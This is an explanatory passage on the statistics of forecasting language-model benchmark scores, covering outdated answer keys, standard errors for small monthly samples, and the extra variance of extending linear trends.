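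A benchmark's answer key can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions with changeable answers in five popular tests of factual knowledge. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers to these questions no longer matched what an automated web search found. Reviewers judged about 90% of the search results they checked to be accurate. One key still named China as the most populous country, so a model that answered India would lose a point. Depending on the model and test, models lost points for up-to-date answers on 8% to 24% of these questions. Users should correct the answers before interpreting a fall in the score as a decline in the model.

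### Few questions in each period

Dividing a benchmark into months leaves fewer questions for each score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends treating scores as estimates with standard errors. For a test marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. LiveCodeBench averages about 44 problems a month, so a monthly score has a standard error of up to 7.5 points. With a standard error of 7.5 points, two months' scores would differ by about 8.5 points on average even if nothing had changed. That difference is as large as the error of the latest-score forecasts, so much of the forecast error could be due to chance.

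Noise also helps explain why exponential smoothing beat the latest score for monthly data but not for yearly data. The study's medical datasets have roughly 10,000 questions per year and 750 per month, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 0.5 points for a year and 1.7 points for a month. Averaging several months reduces the noise but brings in older data, which is the same trade-off that the adaptive rolling window is meant to balance.

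The standard formula can mislead when a test has few questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars that rely on the central limit theorem when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. LiveCodeBench's last month has only 12 problems. If a model solved all 12, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves 80% of such problems would get a perfect score 7% of the time. Related questions add less information than unrelated ones, so Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. For example, ten questions about one election would form one group.

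Uneven sample sizes don't fully explain the advantage of recent scores. When Thomas and colleagues cut every month to 32 problems and left out the final month, the latest score still reduced the error by an average of 36.6%. But their monthly LiveCodeBench results cover only 12 target months. Testing 28 models gives 336 forecasts, but these aren't independent, because an unusually hard month affects all the models at once.

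### Extending a short trend

For yearly scores, the linear trend did worse than simply repeating the latest score, probably in part because a line through a few points magnifies their noise. Suppose that each of n past scores has an independent error with variance σ². When the line is extended by one period, the variance due to these errors is

2(2n + 1)/(n(n − 1)) × σ².

Using the latest score as the forecast gives a variance of σ². A line extended one period ahead has 2.3 times that variance when fitted to three past scores, 1.1 times when fitted to five, and 0.38 times when fitted to 12. This may be why the linear trend did better than the latest score on the monthly data, where every forecast had at least 12 months of history. Forecasting further ahead requires more past scores. A line fitted to five scores has a variance of 5.1σ² when extended five periods.

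A trend can also end. In the example with models C and D, extending the lines gives D a lead of about 22 points in 2030, while using the latest scores keeps the lead at its 2025 level of three points. Five years of scores aren't enough to tell which forecast is closer, and the study compared these predictors only one period ahead. A company that plans to keep its model until 2030 could test both methods on older questions, for example by using scores from 2016 to 2020 to predict those for 2025, and rely on whichever does better.
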